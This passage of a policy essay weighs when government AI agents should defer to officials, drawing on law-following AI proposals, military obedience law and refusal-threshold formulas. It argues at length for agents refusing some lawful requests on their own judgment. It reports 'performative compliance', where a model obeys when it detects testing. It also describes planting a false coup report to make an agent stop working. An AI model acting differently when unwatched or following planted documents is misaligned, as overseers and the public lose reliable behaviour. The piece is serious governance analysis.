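His complaint about a private veto is also much weaker when a developer publishes its refusals before anyone signs a contract, because the ministry can buy something else. The Washington judges gave Anthropic little credit for its openness. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can create a supply chain risk by controlling what a product will do, even with noble intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's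 demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, a developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain orders might qualify as a risk.

Most large suppliers have avoided that problem by agreeing. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a 1 May department statement that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would supply AI to the department's classified networks for "lawful operational use".

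### Deferring only within the law

*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. The opposite is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble, and so has no reason to obey it when it expects nobody to find out.

Their prison example shows why suing afterwards may not be enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine of an inmate who insulted a guard, permanently damaging the inmate's eyesight. Even if an American inmate cannot sue the state, he can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay the warden's damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the inmate could not sue it, because the law allows such claims only against a "person". He would get nothing, since there would be no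 warden whose damages the state could pay, and the medical staff would have acted on a note they believed.

O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer the law to a developer's own values as the limit on obedience. They recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini, in an attempt at diversity, drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Critics took this as evidence that a few companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Elected legislatures, by contrast, make statutes, and courts can settle disputes about what those statutes mean. This is a good answer to the charge of a private veto, because an agent that refuses an illegal search is enforcing the legislature's decision against an official who ignored it.

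In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose requiring government AI agents to follow the law, though not every law or in every agency. They insist on this requirement for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and prisons, but not necessarily for an agent that designs leaflets for national parks. They single out constitutional and criminal law as the core. They suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents follow the law, and that agencies prove this before deployment.

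It is unclear whether developers can build such an agent. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", where a model obeys the law when it detects a test but behaves differently when oversight weakens. An agent trained on values could fail in the same way, so this risk is a reason to keep monitoring agents after deployment rather than to prefer values to law.

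### Unsettled law, and whose reading counts

Suppose the agent is 80 percent confident that the emergency decree does not cover every demonstrator's phone. It could act on its own reading, but *Law-Following AI* warns that an agent might sincerely reach a very unorthodox view of the law, and that acting on such views could destabilise the legal system.

The paper describes it as more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. American federal judges already do this when they must apply state law that the state's courts have not settled. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, so the agent could not count on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. The method also gives little guidance on the many rules for the executive branch that are unlikely to reach a court.

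Basing refusals on predicted court rulings is riskier where the government controls the courts. Suppose a decree orders an AI agent to carry out a search that would identify demonstrators. If the judges are independent, the agent might predict an 80 percent chance that they would reject the search. If the ruling party has replaced them with loyalists, that chance might be only 10 percent. An agent that refused whenever the chance exceeded 50 percent would protect the demonstrators in the first country and identify them in the second. It could avoid this by predicting what an independent court would decide, but then it would have to judge which courts are independent.

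An AI agent that follows the law still needs a refusal threshold. O'Keefe et al. leave open how much legal risk an agent may take. Suppose officials request 1,000 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of being illegal. An agent that refuses any action with more than a 5 percent chance of being illegal will refuse them all, although about 900 are lawful. An agent with a 50 percent threshold will carry them all out, including about 100 that are illegal. Designers cannot determine from the law which outcome is worse.

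In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002, the office advised that pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or a similarly serious injury. It withdrew the opinion in 2004. An AI agent bound by the office's interpretations would have applied that definition for almost two years. But ignoring those interpretations might intrude on the president's constitutional powers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that Congress could still require law-following agents, but they call this an open question.

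If courts have the last word, a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government agent at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of any one judge's unusual views, but it would take longer.

Choosing who interprets the law does not settle how to interpret it. Suppose a statute forbids ministries to keep a register of citizens' political opinions, and a ministry asks for a table of who attended which party's rallies. The table contains no opinions, so an agent that follows the letter of the law might produce it. An agent that considers the statute's purpose would treat the table as a register of opinions, because attending a party's rallies suggests support for it. Hernandez Delgado argues that reading for purpose requires moral and social judgment,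 which brings back the values that following the law was supposed to avoid. That overstates the problem, since parliamentary debates and earlier rulings usually limit which purposes a judge can plausibly find. But the developer still has to choose a method, and officials will notice which one permits more of their requests.

More than forty scholars debated the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a worry that agents might enforce rules far more rigidly than legislators expected. Many people who approve of speed limits, for example, would hate a car that could never exceed them. The participants also discussed an autonomous weapon that endangers the soldiers relying on it by wrongly refusing to fire at a lawful target. But few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain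 a government's AI agents less than it restrains its human staff.

### Refusing what the law allows

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act received the two-thirds majority the constitution required, after the government had arrested many Communist deputies and kept the rest away. A law-following agent might have objected to how the government got that vote, but it would have had a much weaker basis for refusing to carry out the hundreds of laws that followed, most of which were formally valid.

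Cases like this, and the "executive coups" that Tom Davidson describes, are the main argument for letting an agent refuse lawful requests, as Anthropic's rule on illegitimate power already allows. *Law-Following AI* favors a legal test, but it supplies part of the reasoning: with obedient machines, an aspiring dictator would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants.

Law can also fall behind technology. According to the Internet Governance Project, American authorities may legally buy location data, browsing histories and financial records, and use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of people's lives. Doing this to a whole population once took too much labor, so legislators had little need to forbid it. A law-following AI agent would therefore do it if asked. Anthropic asked for a contract term against bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information,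 and the Pentagon refused.

One objection is that people disagree about legitimacy far more than about legality, and there is no court to settle the disagreement. A model that treats a government as illegitimate is taking a political side. It may also be wrong. For example, someone who wanted to disrupt flood warnings could hide a false report of a coup among the documents the model reads, to make it stop working for the government.

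A narrower test avoids some of this. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that American judges should leave most policy to elected politicians but step in when those in power block voters from replacing them, or when a majority systematically disadvantages a minority. An agent could adopt a similar test. It would then help collect a harsh tax that it considered unfair, because voters can repeal it, but refuse to help cancel an election, track opposition organisers or hide records from an auditor, even if a statute allowed it. The ministry's search of a whole demonstration comes close to tracking opposition organisers, so the agent would need strong evidence that the search was really about arson.

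Even this version is hard to apply when two authorities each claim to be defending the constitution. Suppose a president dissolves parliament and parliament dismisses the president on the same day. *Law-Following AI* quotes a proposal that military AI systems either follow their best interpretation of the law in such crises or "default to sitting them out" and leave the matter to human soldiers. The second option limits the damage from a misjudgment, but it hinders whichever side depends more on AI, and that could be the side resisting a coup.

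### Applying the courts' reasons to an AI

Judges defer for several reasons, and an AI changes how much each is worth.

An official's democratic mandate is a stronger objection to a refusal based on a developer's own values than to a court's ruling, because a court at least has a constitutional role in government. The mandate is a weak objection when an agent refuses because a statute forbids the act, since the legislature has a mandate too. Refusals that protect elections or a free opposition fall in between. They override the current majority to preserve the process that produces majorities, which is a respectable reason for a court to intervene but a less comfortable one for a company.

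The argument for deferring to officials' expertise has two parts, one about their legal skill and one about their knowledge of the facts. The first is much weaker for an AI. O'Keefe and colleagues report that when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took law school exams in 2022, its best grade was a B, while the company's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. The second is often stronger, because an agent may have only the official's message, whereas a judge can order a ministry to hand over documents. An agent should therefore defer more on questions of fact, such as whether arsonists are active, than on questions of law, such as what the decree means. The factual argument weakens as a ministry gives the agent access to its files, so the same model could properly defer less in one department than in another.

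Courts hesitate to upset arrangements on which people have relied. Officials also rely on AI tools, and an unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation can do more harm than one they knew about beforehand. In March 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in its war with Iran while planning to stop using Anthropic's products within six months (Rosen, 2026). The Washington judges observed that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", so the customer has to trust each new version as well as the current one. This reliance is a strong reason for a developer to be predictable and announce changes early, but a weak reason for deference, because an agent that always refuses a known class of requests is just as predictable as one that always complies. Citizens have settled expectations too. Someone who walked past a demonstration, for example, probably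 assumed that nobody would ever search 20,000 phone records to find out who was there.

A court has more reason to let a doubtful act stand if voters, auditors or a higher court may correct it later. For an AI agent, the strength of this reason depends on whether someone will review its work before harm occurs. If the agent drafts a warrant application, an independent judge will read it, so the agent can help despite moderate doubts as long as it includes them in the draft. If it runs the search itself and sends the names straight to arrest teams, no one checks the work first. Governments buy agents partly to remove intermediate steps, so this reason for deference will tend to weaken as they automate more. Courts also mostly review acts afterwards, with a record to examine, while an agent has to decide beforehand.

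The reviewer's own fallibility is the strongest of these reasons for an AI. Models make errors that no competent clerk would make, outsiders can mislead them, and every copy may repeat the same mistake. But an agent that defers also needs judgment, for example to recognise a forged authorisation, and every copy of it will repeat a wrongful compliance too. Fallibility is a better argument for choosing the response that does the least damage if wrong than for deference. That usually means asking a question or declining openly rather than sabotaging the work or alerting the press, though in an emergency it may mean helping.

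### The soldier and the manifestly unlawful order

All these reasons come from people who rank above or alongside the official they review. An agent works under the official, as a soldier works under an officer, and military law has its own standard for subordinates.

On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim. Most were coming home from work and did not know a curfew had begun. The police said they had followed orders to shoot anyone outside. A military court convicted eight of them and held that a soldier must refuse an order when its illegality is so plain that a black flag seems to fly over it. Some other officers who had received the same orders let villagers go home.

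Many legal systems have a similar rule. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier can plead obedience to orders unless he knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful. Soldiers generally have to presume that an order is lawful unless it is manifestly unlawful. They may refuse an order that is illegal but not plainly so, but if a court later finds that the order was lawful, they have committed an offence.

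Like a soldier, an AI agent often has one instruction, little background and no time for a hearing. If it refuses, it withholds its own work but leaves the order in force. The rule for soldiers is also simple enough to apply in a crisis, and it would stop the assassination of a political rival that Justice Sotomayor imagined.

Courts use the "manifestly unlawful" standard to decide when to punish a soldier for obeying an order, which is a different question from when he should refuse. Suppose a soldier is 60 percent sure that an order to fire on a crowd is illegal. A court may well excuse him for obeying, because it is unfair to punish a frightened subordinate for misjudging a hard question. Yet if killing people unlawfully is 9 times as bad as wrongly refusing a lawful order, he should refuse whenever the probability of illegality exceeds 10 percent. As O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out,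 AI agents cannot be meaningfully punished. The concern about fairness therefore does not apply to them, which removes much of the reason for such a high threshold.

Ordinary understanding is also too low a standard for a system that can check the statute in seconds. A young conscript might not know that the decree covers only suspects named in a warrant, but an agent with the text should. Much of what an agent would do for a repressive government is neither manifestly lawful nor manifestly unlawful. A table of names looks the same whether it will help to convict an arsonist or to round up a party's members. The standard works best for visible violence, but an agent at a ministry will mostly handle records.

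Military discipline is another justification for the presumption of lawfulness, since an army could hardly function if every private debated every order. One soldier's refusal may encourage others, but it seldom disables the army. If a whole force runs on copies of one model, a refusal by that model disables the force, so a wrongful refusal does more harm. Wrongful compliance also does more harm, because every copy would comply and there would be no equivalent of the officers who let villagers through on other roads.

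The soldier's rule therefore fits an agent's position better than any judicial standard, but only as a minimum. An agent should refuse whatever a decent conscript would have to refuse. It needs a different rule for the larger number of requests that are only doubtful, because it has time to ask questions and does not risk a court martial.

### A presumption that weakens as the stakes rise

Few people in this debate want the same presumption for every official request. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI use in prisons before its use for park leaflets, and OpenAI generally presumes good intentions but rules out mass surveillance. A designer could extend this approach by trusting officials on routine work and requiring more from them as the possible harm grows. The formula for a refusal threshold is one way to do this. The ratios here are invented for illustration.

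| Request | Wrongful compliance compared with wrongful refusal | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a press release | A third as bad | 75% |
| Stop a benefit payment that an appeal can restore | Equally bad | 50% |
| Name people whose phones were near a fire | 9 times as bad | 10% |
| Name everyone at an opposition rally | 99 times as bad | 1% |

For the rally, this amounts to a presumption against the official. If one such request in ten is illegitimate, the agent refuses until it sees evidence at least 11 times as likely in a legitimate case as in an illegitimate one. With the approval rates assumed earlier, a warrant from an independent judge is 9 times as likely, which would lower the probability that the request is illegitimate from 10 percent to just over 1 percent, almost enough for the agent to comply. A fire report that the agent could verify with the fire brigade might provide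 the remaining evidence needed. An official with a real case would have both the warrant and the report, which an official compiling a register would struggle to produce.

The factors that weaken the presumption do so in different ways, and a careless designer could count one of them twice. High stakes and irreversibility make a mistake worse, so they should affect the threshold for refusing. Signs of pretext are evidence about the request, so they should affect the estimated probability of abuse. Suppose the ministry changes its explanation, which is 4 times as likely if the official is dishonest. The probability rises from 10 to 31 percent, and an agent with a 50 percent threshold should still comply or ask a question. If the designer also lowers the threshold to 25 percent because the explanation changed, the agent will refuse only because the same evidence was counted twice. A request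 aimed at opponents can properly affect both numbers, because such requests are more often abusive and do more damage when they are.

Officials will try to keep their requests in the lenient classes. A ministry that wants 20,000 names can send 1,000 requests for 20 names each. If stricter rules begin at 1,000 names, it can ask for 999. It can also describe opposition organisers as "public order contacts". The agent can resist the first two tactics by judging the running total, but only if it can see what other offices and other copies of the agent have already supplied. To resist the third, it has to check who the people are as well as what the ministry calls them. If strictness rises gradually, officials have no threshold to exploit, but honest officials will find it harder to know what they need to provide.

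The design is fairly good at limiting the harm an outsider can do by planting a false report of a coup. The report might stop the agent from naming demonstrators, which would usually be a tolerable error. But it should not stop the agent from sending flood warnings, because the presumption in favour of routine and urgent public services is much harder to overcome.

Inconsistency is harder to fix. Suppose a request is so close to the threshold that the agent's answer varies with chance or small differences in wording, and it refuses 70 percent of the time. Two offices that send the same request will get different answers 42 percent of the time. One town's police will get data that the next town's police are refused, for no defensible reason. Broad classes with fixed requirements, such as a verified warrant for any list of more than a few names, would make the answers more uniform, but more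 of them would be wrong in unusual cases.

Some differences in how an agent treats officials could be systematic rather than random. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to use a protected characteristic when deciding whom to trust, for example by refusing men more readily because men commit more violent crime. An agent that looks for signs of bad faith could similarly come to distrust officials who write in a second language or work in a region with a bad reputation. A developer can test for this by sending identical requests under different names, but bias is harder to detect if the agent has learned to distrust a style of writing.

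### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to choose the ratios in every design, and everyone who might do so has an interest in the result. Hegseth would leave the choice to the government that makes the requests, which is like letting a defendant choose the standard of proof. If a developer sets the threshold alone, people can object that nobody elected it, and it may lower the threshold to win a contract. The Internet Governance Project still wants companies to play a larger part, because they know their systems best and notice risks early. But it recognises that a competitor can immediately undercut a company that refuses, so it wants laws that protect such companies from retaliation and open their rules to scrutiny.

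Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that a private company and the Pentagon should not settle the matter between them, and has called on Congress to act. A legislature is the most defensible choice because it has a mandate, debates in public, and is not usually the body that sends the requests. It could specify which requests need a warrant, which need a human decision, and which no agency may make, and leave developers to work out numerical thresholds from those rules.

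The same answer could do harm elsewhere. Verfassungsblog (2026) points out that stronger state control over technology companies may protect rights in a consolidated democracy but enable further restrictions where institutions have weakened. A parliament that had just handed its lawmaking power to the government, as Germany's did with the Enabling Act of 1933, would set the threshold wherever the government wanted.

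Dividing the power to set grounds for refusal offers some protection. A legislature could set minimum grounds that no ministry may waive, and developers could add stricter ones if they published them before signing a contract. A ministry that disliked the additions could choose another supplier, but it could not punish the developer for having them. A government determined to ban every model that refuses it could still defeat this arrangement, but it would have to act openly, and the ban would be evidence about its intentions.

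Someone also has to watch for changes to the threshold for refusal after it is set. A judge who rules against a ministry keeps the same job and applies the same law afterward, but a developer can retrain a model soon after a ministry complains, and demonstrators affected by the change would have no way of knowing. The developer therefore needs to publish its rules and each change to them, with the reason for the change and the name of any government that asked for it.
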